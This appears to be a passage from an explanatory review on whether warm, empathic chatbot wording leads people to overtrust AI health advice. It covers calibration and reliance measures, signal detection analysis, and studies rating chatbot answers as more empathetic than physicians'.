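# Warmth, empathic tone and overtrust in AI health advice

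## What warmth, trust and overtrust mean, and how overtrust is measured

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions about symptoms, test results and treatments, and readers in several studies have rated their answers as more empathetic than physicians'. Overtrust in AI health advice means trusting the advice more than its accuracy warrants. Researchers in psychology, medicine and human-computer interaction study whether a caring manner causes overtrust by making people more willing to accept advice, whether or not it is correct.

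In an invented example, someone who flew home two days ago tells a chatbot that one calf is swollen and sore, and asks whether to see a doctor. The chatbot replies: "The most likely cause is a strained muscle from sitting still. Rest the leg, massage it twice a day, and see a doctor if the swelling has not gone in two weeks." A second version of the reply gives the same advice word for word, but opens with "I'm sorry, that sounds really uncomfortable, and it makes sense that you'd want to check," and closes with "Be gentle with yourself, and write back any time." Both replies are wrong because pain and swelling in one calf after a long flight can be signs of a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break off and lodge in the lungs. This person needs a medical assessment the same day.

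One question is whether the person is more likely to stay at home after the second reply. Another, which is easier to forget, is whether the same kind words would have made the person more likely to go to the hospital if the chatbot had correctly advised it. A warm tone could plausibly make people more likely to follow both wrong and correct advice. Whether it helps or harms would then depend on how often the chatbot is right and how serious its mistakes are.

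More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In January 2026 the figure was 230 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use chatbots for health and a quarter use them to diagnose symptoms.

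### Warmth, competence and expressed empathy

The idea of warmth comes from social psychology. In the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, people judge others mainly on two dimensions. Warmth is the impression that someone is friendly and means well. Competence is the impression that they can do what they set out to do. A group can be rated high on one and low on the other. In Fiske and colleagues' American samples, the common stereotype of elderly people was high on warmth and low on competence, and the stereotype of rich people was the reverse.

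The distinction matters a lot for health advice because only competence bears directly on whether the advice is right. In the calf example, the extra sentences give the reader some reason to think the chatbot is friendly, but no reason to think it knows more about leg problems. Readers may still let one impression influence the other, and experiments have to test whether they do.

Expressed empathy means words that acknowledge and respond to a person's feelings, such as "That sounds really uncomfortable," whatever the writer or system feels. It is a property of the text, whereas warmth is the reader's impression, so empathic words don't guarantee warmth. Some people will find a line about being gentle with yourself kind, and others will find it canned. Adding such lines to an answer changes its expressed empathy, but an experimenter has to ask readers whether the answer came across as warm.

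Fluency and sycophancy are related to these terms but distinct from them. Fluency is how easily people read and understand a text, and they may take that ease as a sign that the text is true. The neutral reply about the calf is already quite fluent. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answer less accurate, so it changes the content of the reply. It would be sycophancy if the person had written "I'm sure it's just a strain" and the chatbot had dropped a correct warning in order to agree. In the calf example, only the tone changes.

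### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, defines trust as an attitude, the belief that an adviser will help when one is uncertain and has something at stake. Much of this research uses that definition. Lee and See were writing about automation such as autopilots and industrial controls, but their definition fits chatbots fairly well, since the person with the sore calf is uncertain and has a good deal at stake.

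Lee and See also named three things people base their trust on: performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, likewise ties trust in AI to believing that the system is capable and that it acts with good intent. Warmth plausibly feeds the second belief. It is reasonable to care about a human adviser's intentions, since the adviser might be selling something. It's much less clear what we can infer about anyone's intentions from a chatbot's friendly sentence, and good intentions would not make the advice about massage any safer.

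Reliance is the behaviour of following advice when making a decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experimental paper on how people choose among AI advisers, likewise distinguishes trust, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, from acting on that party's advice. The paper also cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system giving it. For example, someone with no doctor to call at three in the morning may doubt a chatbot but follow its advice anyway. People can also trust advice without relying on it. A person may believe a chatbot's reassuring reply about their calf and still go to hospital because their spouse insists.

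Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which they called distrust, is trust below it. They also called for resolution, meaning that a person's trust should rise and fall with the system's ability. Resolution matters for chatbots because their ability varies so much from question to question. A model may explain a cholesterol result very well but judge the urgency of a swollen calf badly. Someone who trusts it equally on both questions could have the right level of trust on average, but too little on the first and too much on the second.

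Yarza Navarro-Schär illustrates overtrust with a lawsuit. A pastor from Florida is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT repeatedly classed his symptoms as harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor while people around him urged him to go to hospital. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. If the allegations are true, he accepted wrong advice, which is called overreliance. It is harder to say whether he also overtrusted the chatbot. If a model is right 80% of the time and a patient believes exactly that, the patient's trust is perfectly calibrated, but a patient who follows every answer will still follow wrong advice one time in five. One bad outcome can therefore prove overreliance, but establishing overtrust requires comparing a person's level of trust with the adviser's record over many answers.

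### The four outcomes

Advice can be correct or wrong, and a person can accept it or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong advice | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

The patient who stays at home with the swollen calf belongs in the bottom left cell. A patient who doesn't go to hospital when a chatbot correctly advises it belongs in the top right cell, and may be in just as much danger. Calibrated reliance takes up two cells because it means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

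Real health advice fits the table less neatly. One answer can contain a correct diagnosis and a wrong instruction about what to do next. People can also respond without accepting or rejecting the advice, for example by ringing a pharmacist to check. Experimenters mostly avoid these problems by giving people a question with one correct answer and recording what they choose. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it removes the option of getting a second opinion, which may be the most useful safeguard people have at home.

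### Acceptance rates and switching rates

The simplest measures are the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of wrong advice that they accept. Researchers need both because a warm tone that raises acceptance looks purely beneficial if an experiment includes only correct answers, and purely harmful if it includes only wrong ones.

There is a complication even with both percentages in hand. Suppose a nurse takes part, already knows that a swollen calf after a flight needs urgent attention, and reads a chatbot's correct advice to that effect. The nurse agrees with the advice, but it hasn't influenced anything. Max Schemmer and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by having people answer twice, once before they see the advice and once after. Two measures follow, and each uses only the cases where the advice could have changed the result:

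- Relative AI reliance: among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both scores should be as close to 100% as possible. Someone who always defers scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who never defers gets the opposite.

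Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, applied these measures to 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system the researchers built to look up and cite medical sources. The physicians judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched 64.3% of the time when they had been wrong and CORA was right. When CORA was wrong and they had been right, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, which means they gave up a correct answer in about a third of those cases.

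The switching rates come from a fairly small part of the data. In only 219 of the study's 736 decisions was the physician wrong and CORA correct, or the reverse. Just 48 involved a correct physician and a wrong CORA, which is why the 95% confidence interval on the second switching rate is wide, from 51% to 78%. Experiments on overreliance often have this problem, because better advisers make fewer mistakes to study unless the researchers plant some.

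Asking for a first answer has its own drawbacks. A layperson with a sore leg often asks because they have no answer of their own. Having to commit to one may also make people less willing to change their minds than they would be at home. The field also hasn't agreed on terms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes for measuring reliance. When a person starts out wrong and ends up right by following correct advice, one scheme counts this as "correct AI reliance" and another as "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing two studies of "overreliance" therefore requires checking what each one counted. The paper also finds little research on whether the schemes are valid across domains.

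### Sensitivity and response bias

People might accept more advice because they have become better at recognizing good advice, or more willing to accept any advice. Researchers can separate these two explanations using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals in noise.

The theory treats each piece of advice as producing some feeling of plausibility in the reader. Correct advice feels more plausible on average, but the feelings vary, so the two bell curves overlap and some wrong advice feels better than some correct advice. The reader sets a threshold and accepts whatever lands above it. Let H be the acceptance rate for correct advice and F the acceptance rate for wrong advice. Then

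d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d' (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. Someone who accepts both kinds at the same rate has a d' of zero, whatever that rate is. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative for someone who is generally ready to accept advice and positive for someone who is generally reluctant to.

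The formulas assume that the two curves have the same spread, which may not be true. They also fail when someone accepts all or none of one kind of advice, because z is then infinite, so researchers usually make a small correction to the rates. Neither problem is serious as long as people treat d' as an estimate from a model.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. When the tone is neutral, readers accept 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. When the tone is warm, they accept 75% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones.

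| | Neutral tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, correct answers (H) | 60% | 75% |
| Acceptance rate, wrong answers (F) | 40% | 57% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Response bias (c) | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Correct answers accepted, if 80 of 100 are correct | 48 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, if 80 of 100 are correct | 8 | 11.4 |
| Correct answers accepted, if 50 of 100 are correct | 30 | 37.5 |
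| Wrong answers accepted, if 50 of 100 are correct | 20 | 28.5 |

With the neutral tone, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d' is about 0.5 and c is zero. With the warm tone, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.57) is 0.18, so d' is still about 0.5, but c falls to −0.43. Readers tell good answers from bad ones about as well as before, but they are more likely to accept an answer, whether it is good or bad.

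With 80 correct answers in 100, the warm tone leads readers to accept 12 more correct answers and 3.4 more wrong ones. If the harm from accepting a wrong answer equals the benefit from accepting a correct one, readers are much better off with the warm tone. It does net harm only if the harm is more than 12 / 3.4, or about 3.5, times the benefit.

When half the answers are wrong, the same tone leads the same readers to accept 7.5 more correct answers and 8.5 more wrong ones. The tone then does net harm even if accepting a wrong answer matters only as much as accepting a correct one, and the break-even ratio falls to about 0.9. At 90% accuracy, the ratio would be about 8. In general, for a chatbot that is right a share p of the time, the ratio is p times the rise in H, divided by (1 − p) times the rise in F.

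So the same shift in readers' behaviour can be helpful with one chatbot and dangerous with another, or with the same chatbot on a different kind of question. A ratio of 3.5 is hard to reach for advice on a blocked nose, where a mistake means a few uncomfortable days. It is easily reached for the swollen calf, where wrongly staying at home could be fatal and rightly staying at home saves an afternoon in a waiting room. Accuracy may also be worst where mistakes do the most harm. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were. A chatbot with an average accuracy of 80% could still be dangerous if its errors cluster in emergencies.

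The example also shows how the most obvious measure of success can mislead. That measure is the share of answers that readers handle correctly, by accepting correct ones and rejecting wrong ones. With 80 correct answers in 100, the share rises from 60% under the neutral tone to 68.6% under the warm one, but only because readers accept more answers from a source that is usually right, not because their judgement has improved. With half the answers wrong, the share slips from 60% to 59%. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, make the general point that the joint accuracy of people and AI can't be used to diagnose reliance, since the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from getting better at telling correct advice from wrong.

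Their own experiment is an example of the first kind, though it concerned used cars rather than health, and the cue was agreement rather than warmth. The 240 participants judged car prices with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the written specifications. Some participants also saw what each assessment had concluded. The researchers set the system to be right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement didn't indicate that the advice was correct. Participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more, and were no better at telling when it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree didn't change what participants did.

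Warmth could work in the same way. If a chatbot is equally kind in every answer, its kindness can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it can move c. It might also lower d' if people who feel looked after check less carefully. That would be worse, because some of the extra wrong answers they accept would not be offset by extra correct ones.

A persuasive feature of an answer may change d' as well as the threshold, c. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when physicians thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer, they switched to correct advice 76.9% of the time and gave up their own correct answer for wrong advice 65.2% of the time. When they saw no supporting citation, the figures were 34% and 8%. If each pair is treated as H and F, d' is about 0.35 and c is −0.56 with apparent support, compared with about 1.0 and 0.91 without it. This calculation is rough because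 it rests on 23 and 25 cases of wrong advice, and because H comes from questions the physicians first got wrong, while F comes from questions they first got right. The physicians also rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing.

### Why a trust rating is not enough

In many studies of tone, readers see a neutral or a warm answer and then rate how much they trust it on a questionnaire, say from 1 to 7. If the warm version scores 5.2 and the neutral one 4.6, the difference doesn't show that warmth causes overtrust.

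Overtrust means trusting a chatbot more than its accuracy warrants, but the questionnaire measured only trust. A rise from 4.6 to 5.2 brings people closer to calibrated trust if the chatbot is excellent and they had been too wary of it, but if the chatbot is poor, 4.6 was already too high. Even when the chatbot's accuracy is known, it is hard to compare with these ratings, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to "right 80% of the time". A researcher could instead ask readers how many of the chatbot's next ten answers they expect to be correct, and compare that with how many are. This would still measure only the overall level of trust, and a reader whose overall level matches the chatbot's accuracy may still believe the incorrect answers.

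People's attitudes towards an AI system may also differ from their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their own reliance on an AI system more highly did follow its recommendations more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = .425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the system's recommendations. Ratings are therefore some evidence about behaviour, but a small rise in rated trust may come with no change in what people do.

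A trust rating that perfectly predicted how much advice people accept overall still wouldn't show whether they accept more wrong advice. In the worked example, readers of the warm answers would presumably report more trust. They would also report more trust if the tone had raised acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75% and left acceptance of wrong answers at 40%, which would be an improvement. Other favourable ratings call for the same caution. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of Americans who use chatbots for health call the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% call it somewhat helpful. But the reassuring reply about the calf would also have seemed very helpful for at least a day or two, and most of these people have no independent way to check what they are told.

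Trust ratings are more informative when readers rate each answer separately and some of the answers are wrong. If people trust the wrong answers as much as the correct ones, they evidently can't tell them apart. If a warm tone raises trust in the wrong answers specifically, that is a warning sign. To show that warmth causes overreliance, though, researchers need to vary the tone while keeping the medical content the same, include both correct and wrong advice, and record what people decide to do.

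## Studies that rate chatbot answers as more empathetic than physicians'

Much of the interest in chatbots' empathy toward patients goes back to *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The researchers randomly selected 195 questions that physicians had answered in October 2022 on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers with verified credentials answer medical questions. That December, soon after ChatGPT's release, they entered each question into a fresh session of the chatbot, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and saved the answer.

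Five licensed health professionals judged the answers, with three assigned to each question. They read the question and then both answers in random order, after the researchers had removed phrases that revealed the author. They picked the better answer, then rated both from 1 to 5 for the quality of the information and for empathy or bedside manner. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations.

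| | Physicians | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Mean quality (1 to 5) | 3.26 | 4.13 |
| Answers of good or very good quality | 22.1% | 78.5% |
| Answers of less than acceptable quality | 27.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean empathy (1 to 5) | 2.15 | 3.65 |
| Answers rated empathetic or very empathetic | 4.6% | 45.1% |
| Mean length | 52 words | 211 words |

ChatGPT's answers were rated at least "empathetic" almost ten times as often as the physicians' (45.1% against 4.6%), mainly because the physicians scored so low. More than half of ChatGPT's answers still fell below that rating. A quarter of the physicians' replies were 17 words or shorter, which left little room to express kindness.

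It is hard to tell why the judges preferred one answer to another. In one example that Ayers and colleagues printed, a runner had hit their head on a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed eight warning signs and told the runner to rush to the emergency room if any appeared in the next 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list, explained concussion and recommended a medical evaluation even if none appeared. The judges rated the physician's information slightly higher (4.67 against 4.33) and ChatGPT's empathy much higher (4.67 against 2.33), and all three preferred ChatGPT's answer. They may have preferred it for its tone or its thoroughness. On a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT scored a little higher on both scales, but two of the three judges preferred the physician's answer.

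Across the whole sample, answers rated as more empathetic also tended to be rated higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.59 for physicians' answers and 0.32 for ChatGPT's. Physicians who take care over the facts may also take care over the tone, or a kind answer may look better informed, which is the possibility that matters for overtrust. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

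### Cancer questions and pooled estimates

*Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media* (Chen, Parsa and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between physicians and chatbots, using 200 cancer questions from the same forum and answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude. Six cancer and palliative care physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, with three rating each answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, physicians' answers averaged 2.43 for empathy, compared with 3.17 for GPT-3.5, 3.28 for GPT-4 and 3.62 for Claude. The chatbots also scored higher on overall quality, by a quarter of a point to just over half a point.

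*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on cancer care in which patients consistently rated chatbots' answers as more empathetic than physicians'.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and healthcare professionals, all using questions or messages from real patients. In 13 of them, at least one chatbot was rated significantly more empathic. Thirteen studies had data that the reviewers could pool, and the average difference was 0.87 standard deviations in ChatGPT's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). The reviewers calculate that this gives a 73% chance that a ChatGPT answer will seem more empathic than a professional's.

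Results varied widely between studies. They ranged from 0.99 standard deviations in favour of the professionals to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT, with Ayers and colleagues' 1.91 near the top. The nine GPT-4 studies averaged 1.03, but they varied so much that, by a standard calculation from the published figures, a tenth study could plausibly find anything from no difference to a difference of about 2.1. The average is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot would compare with the staff of a particular clinic.

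Both exceptions in the review come from dermatology. Reynolds and colleagues had physicians and lay people compare GPT-3.5's answers with dermatologists' answers. The physicians rated the dermatologists' answers as more empathetic. The lay raters also favored the dermatologists, but not by a statistically significant margin. Li and colleagues counted empathic statements in transcripts instead of asking for ratings. Clinicians made more of these statements overall than Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, although the model made more statements of compassion. Like the other chatbots in the review, Med-PaLM 2 had not been instructed to sound empathic.

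The advantage looks smaller outside medicine. *AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI and empathy in general. In most of this research, according to APS Observer's *Teaching* column, independent raters judged replies to short descriptions of people who needed support. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 19 effect sizes pooled in that review favoured AI, with an average Hedges' g of 0.54. Hedges' g is also a difference in standard deviations, so by Howcroft and colleagues' conversion, this average corresponds to about a 65% chance that an AI reply is rated more empathetic than a human one.

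It is well established that these chatbots' written replies are rated as more empathetic than physicians', but the size of the difference is not settled. Much of the argument about these studies is over whether the comparison was fair to the doctors.

### Were the physicians' replies a fair comparison?

The physicians on AskDocs were unpaid volunteers answering strangers, with no access to patients' records and no particular reason to write at length. Quartz made this criticism in July 2026, adding that the chatbot never had to follow up, build trust over weeks or tell anyone something unwelcome. The psychologist Mark Thornton, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, compares a chatbot's empathy to the average guess of a crowd, which is more accurate than most individual guesses because people's errors cancel out. If he is right, we would expect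 ChatGPT to beat a single volunteer, and we can infer little from the result about the best clinicians.

Howcroft and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on the effect of the setting. The five pooled studies that used posts from public forums all found differences of at least 0.80 in favour of ChatGPT. Only Small and colleagues and Reynolds and colleagues used replies that professionals had written to their own patients with access to the patients' records. Small and colleagues found a difference of 0.48 in favour of ChatGPT, and Reynolds and colleagues found one of 0.99 in favour of dermatologists. This fits the idea that forum replies make doctors look colder than they are. But only two studies used replies to the professionals' own patients, and ChatGPT's largest advantage in the review, 2.08, was over hospital staff who handled patients' complaints.

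Studies of emotional support are a better test because the human writers had time and relevant training. Gueorguieva and colleagues recruited people with a psychology background through the freelance site Upwork to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. These writers averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo and well above the two other models in the study. Raters still found the models' answers more empathic, by 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, but this margin was much smaller than the 1.91 on AskDocs, where the human writers were hurried volunteers. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found that AI replies were also rated more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. None of these writers was giving medical advice, so the comparison with physicians is indirect.

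### How much of the difference is length?

ChatGPT's answers on AskDocs were four times as long as the physicians'. A longer answer can seem more caring because it looks like more effort, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that length predicts ratings of compassion. To check this, Ayers and colleagues looked only at the physicians' longer replies. The judges preferred ChatGPT in 71.4% of evaluations when the physician's reply was above the median length, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. Writing more closed much of the gap, though the physicians who wrote longer replies may also have been more committed.

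Chen and colleagues tried to remove the difference in length by telling the chatbots to keep to 125 words, the physicians' average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, but Claude usually wrote more.

| Comparison | Chatbot's words | Physicians' words | Chatbot's lead in empathy (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 211 | 52 | 1.50 |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 136 | 125 | 0.74 |
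| Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 | 140 | 125 | 0.85 |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude | 198 | 125 | 1.19 |

With the same model, GPT-3.5, the lead is about half as large when the answers are similar in length, which suggests that length accounts for much, but not all, of the original result. This estimate is rough because the questions, raters and scale labels also changed between the studies. A small study of breast reconstruction questions in Howcroft and colleagues' review also suggests that length matters. Soroudi and colleagues found no significant advantage for ChatGPT's brief answers over those of plastic surgery staff, but did find one when they combined brief and full answers.

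It isn't obvious that researchers should control for answer length, because people who use chatbots at home get the long answers. If length makes an answer seem kind, it is part of why chatbots seem warm, even though it has nothing to do with feeling. Controlling for length helps explain the preference for chatbot answers but doesn't make that preference go away.

### When patients do the rating

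None of the raters in Howcroft and colleagues' review had asked the questions whose answers they were judging, and some were the researchers themselves. All five judges in Ayers and colleagues' study were coauthors, as were all six in Chen and colleagues'. Neither group knew who had written which answer, which limits bias, but a health professional's rating is a poor substitute for the rating of the patient who asked the question.

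Patients recruited as observers have mostly agreed with the professionals. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a German study by Armbruster and colleagues, which used both patients and specialists as raters, GPT-4's answers averaged 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers averaged 2.70. The two groups differed, however, when Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with rheumatologists on questions about lupus. Only the rheumatologist raters found GPT-4 significantly more empathetic in Chinese, and only the patients did in English.

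The clearest result in favour of clinicians comes from a study of patients reading about their own care. In *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, Samardzic, Curkovic and colleagues (2025) gave 129 people at an emergency eye clinic in Croatia two versions of their discharge instructions, one written by their ophthalmologist and one by GPT-5 from the same clinical facts. Both versions had the same layout and a target length of 130 to 150 words. Patients, who didn't know which was which, rated the clinicians' texts higher for empathy (4.30 against 3.97). The versions did not differ significantly in trust, intention to follow the advice or overall preference. The clinician's text was preferred by 47 patients and GPT-5's by 43, while 39 chose neither.

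The experiment avoids several of the usual objections because the raters were patients with a stake in the text, the doctors were doing their ordinary job and the lengths were similar. But the prompt also removed most of what makes a chatbot sound warm. It asked for a "warm and clear" tone but required a fixed format of diagnosis, therapy, warning signs and follow-up, and banned any closing remark, so GPT-5 had no obvious place to acknowledge that a sore eye must be frightening. The result shows that a newer model's wording doesn't automatically seem kinder than a doctor's. The experiment didn't test how patients would rate the answer GPT-5 gives when someone simply asks about their eye.

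In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a panel of patients rated physicians' and a chatbot's replies to messages from people with cancer. When the messages asked for general education, the panel found the physicians and the chatbot about equally trustworthy and the physicians very slightly more empathetic. When the messages concerned medical decisions, the panel rated 49% of the chatbot's replies as not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy, against 7% of the physicians'. It also found the chatbot's replies less complete. Patients can evidently be critical of a chatbot's answers to serious questions, at least when they have a physician's answer for comparison, which they usually don't have at home.

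Newer models may also be more useful as editors than as authors. Barone and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions from official health websites and an online consultation service. Patients consistently preferred physicians' answers that a model had rewritten, citing clarity and emotional tone. Without instructions to be empathetic, GPT-5 and Claude could write at a university reading level, well above that of the physicians' answers. Barone and colleagues also report that no model surpassed physicians on accuracy and related criteria, but this finding is weaker evidence because they simulated the expert ratings.

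### Single questions about empathy, and written text

Most of these studies measured empathy with one question. Fourteen of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review used unvalidated measures, with wording that varied from "bedside manner" to "how empathetic or friendly" the reply was. A rater who likes an answer overall can easily give it a high mark on any such question. The exception, by Maida and colleagues, used the Consultation and Relational Empathy scale, a validated questionnaire with ten questions on things such as listening and understanding. On this scale, which runs from 10 to 50, people standing in for neurology patients gave ChatGPT 1.38 points more than neurologists. This difference, equal to 0.15 standard deviations, was the smallest of the pooled differences that favoured ChatGPT.

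The evidence is too limited to conclude that the chatbots' advantage disappears with proper measurement. Maida and colleagues used only four patient emails, and their questionnaire was designed for consultations, so some of its questions may fit a written reply badly. Still, the questionnaire is the best instrument and gave one of the weakest results, and researchers could easily repeat the other comparisons with it.

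All the ratings in the review also concern written text, so they miss ways a doctor can show empathy in person, such as nodding, pausing, or noticing that the patient has gone quiet. Wan and colleagues' trial at a hospital reception in China came closest to testing speech. Software transcribed what patients said, GPT-3.5 replied under the supervision of a human who could block unsafe answers, and a synthetic voice read the reply aloud. Raters found the system more empathetic than the reception nurses, but they were reading transcripts. This limitation matters a great deal for any claim that chatbots are more empathetic than doctors in general, but less for someone typing questions into a chatbot, who gets only text anyway.

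Hiding who wrote each answer keeps prejudice for or against AI out of the ratings, but people who use ChatGPT know they are using an AI. Ong and colleagues found that people rate a message as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, studied this effect by reusing the answers from Ayers and colleagues' study and varying who readers thought had written them.

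### Why a preference does not establish overtrust

Even if people do find chatbot answers kinder than physicians', these studies don't show that they trust the answers too much. The researchers compared the answers as written, without planting errors, and the raters had no decision to make about their own health. The studies therefore didn't test whether people would accept wrong advice.

The preference for chatbot answers may have been justified. Chen and colleagues had specialists rate medical accuracy separately, and GPT-4 and Claude scored 3.57 and 3.55 against the physicians' 3.16. Choosing a kind answer over a curt one is not overtrust if the kind answer is also more accurate. The judges in Ayers and colleagues' study also rated ChatGPT's answers higher for quality, but they did not separately assess accuracy or invented information.

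A high rating for quality doesn't guarantee that an answer is safe. In one of Ayers and colleagues' examples, someone had swallowed a toothpick and was afraid of dying. ChatGPT called the worry natural, advised seeing a health care provider about any pain, and said that without symptoms it was "safe to assume" the toothpick had passed through. This was overconfident at best, because although most swallowed toothpicks do pass, some pierce the bowel, and symptoms can take days or weeks to appear. The judges gave the answer 4.67 for quality and 4.33 for empathy, compared with 3.33 and 2.00 for the physician's. The physician was also fairly relaxed, but told the person to mention the toothpick if they went to an emergency room with stomach ache. We can't tell from the ratings whether the kind tone made the judges more lenient, because they didn't see the same advice in a colder tone.

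Few studies in this literature measure trust directly. Richter and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2025 on how language models affect communication between physicians and patients. Of the ten they found, eight measured empathy and two measured perceptions of trust. None was a randomized trial or followed trust over a longer period. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, argue that future evaluations should test whether people recognize errors and rely on advice appropriately, instead of aiming for the highest trust score. Testing whether people recognize errors requires answers that researchers know are wrong, as Shekar and colleagues included in their experiments on trust in AI medical advice.

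## How wording and supposed authorship make an answer seem caring

Ruben and colleagues investigated which words made an answer seem kind and how much that impression depended on who readers thought had written it, neither of which an overall empathy rating shows. They randomly selected 65 of the 195 questions in Ayers and colleagues' study, leaving out those where the reply asked for more information, and recruited people in the United States online. Each person read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer from 1 to 5 on empathy, quality of information, trust, how good it was, and how much they would like a doctor to respond that way ("liking").

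Some people read the physician's answer and others read ChatGPT's. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, so about half were told the wrong author.

| Actual author | Stated author | Empathy | Trust | Quality | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Physician | 3.65 | 3.94 | 4.19 | 3.86 |
| ChatGPT | Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.58 | 3.94 | 3.45 |
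| Physician | Physician | 2.58 | 3.12 | 3.22 | 2.79 |
| Physician | Chatbot | 2.33 | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.60 |

ChatGPT's answers scored about a point higher for empathy than the physicians' answers, regardless of who readers thought had written them. Believing that a physician had written an answer added about 0.3 points, regardless of who actually had. For trust, ChatGPT's answers scored 0.82 points higher, and believing that a physician had written the answer added 0.36. Readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers when they thought a physician had written them. Patients could be in the same position if a clinic sends them AI-drafted messages without telling them.

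Ruben and colleagues report very large effects, such as a partial eta squared of 0.60 for the actual author's effect on empathy (0.14 already counts as large). But they appear to have analysed the average rating for each question, which removes much of the disagreement between individual readers and makes effects look bigger. They also kept only 1,454 of the 2,484 people they recruited, because the rest failed a check of attention, understanding of the question or memory of the stated author. Of those kept, 978 had read that the author was a physician and only 476 that it was a chatbot. If many people didn't take in the chatbot label, its effect in ordinary use may be smaller than reported.

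### What the kinder answers contained

Eleven trained undergraduates scored the same answers for 13 features, on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). They didn't know who had written the answers or that chatbots were involved. In the table, d is the difference between the two authors' scores in standard deviations, and a positive d means ChatGPT's answers had more of the feature.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | d |
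|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
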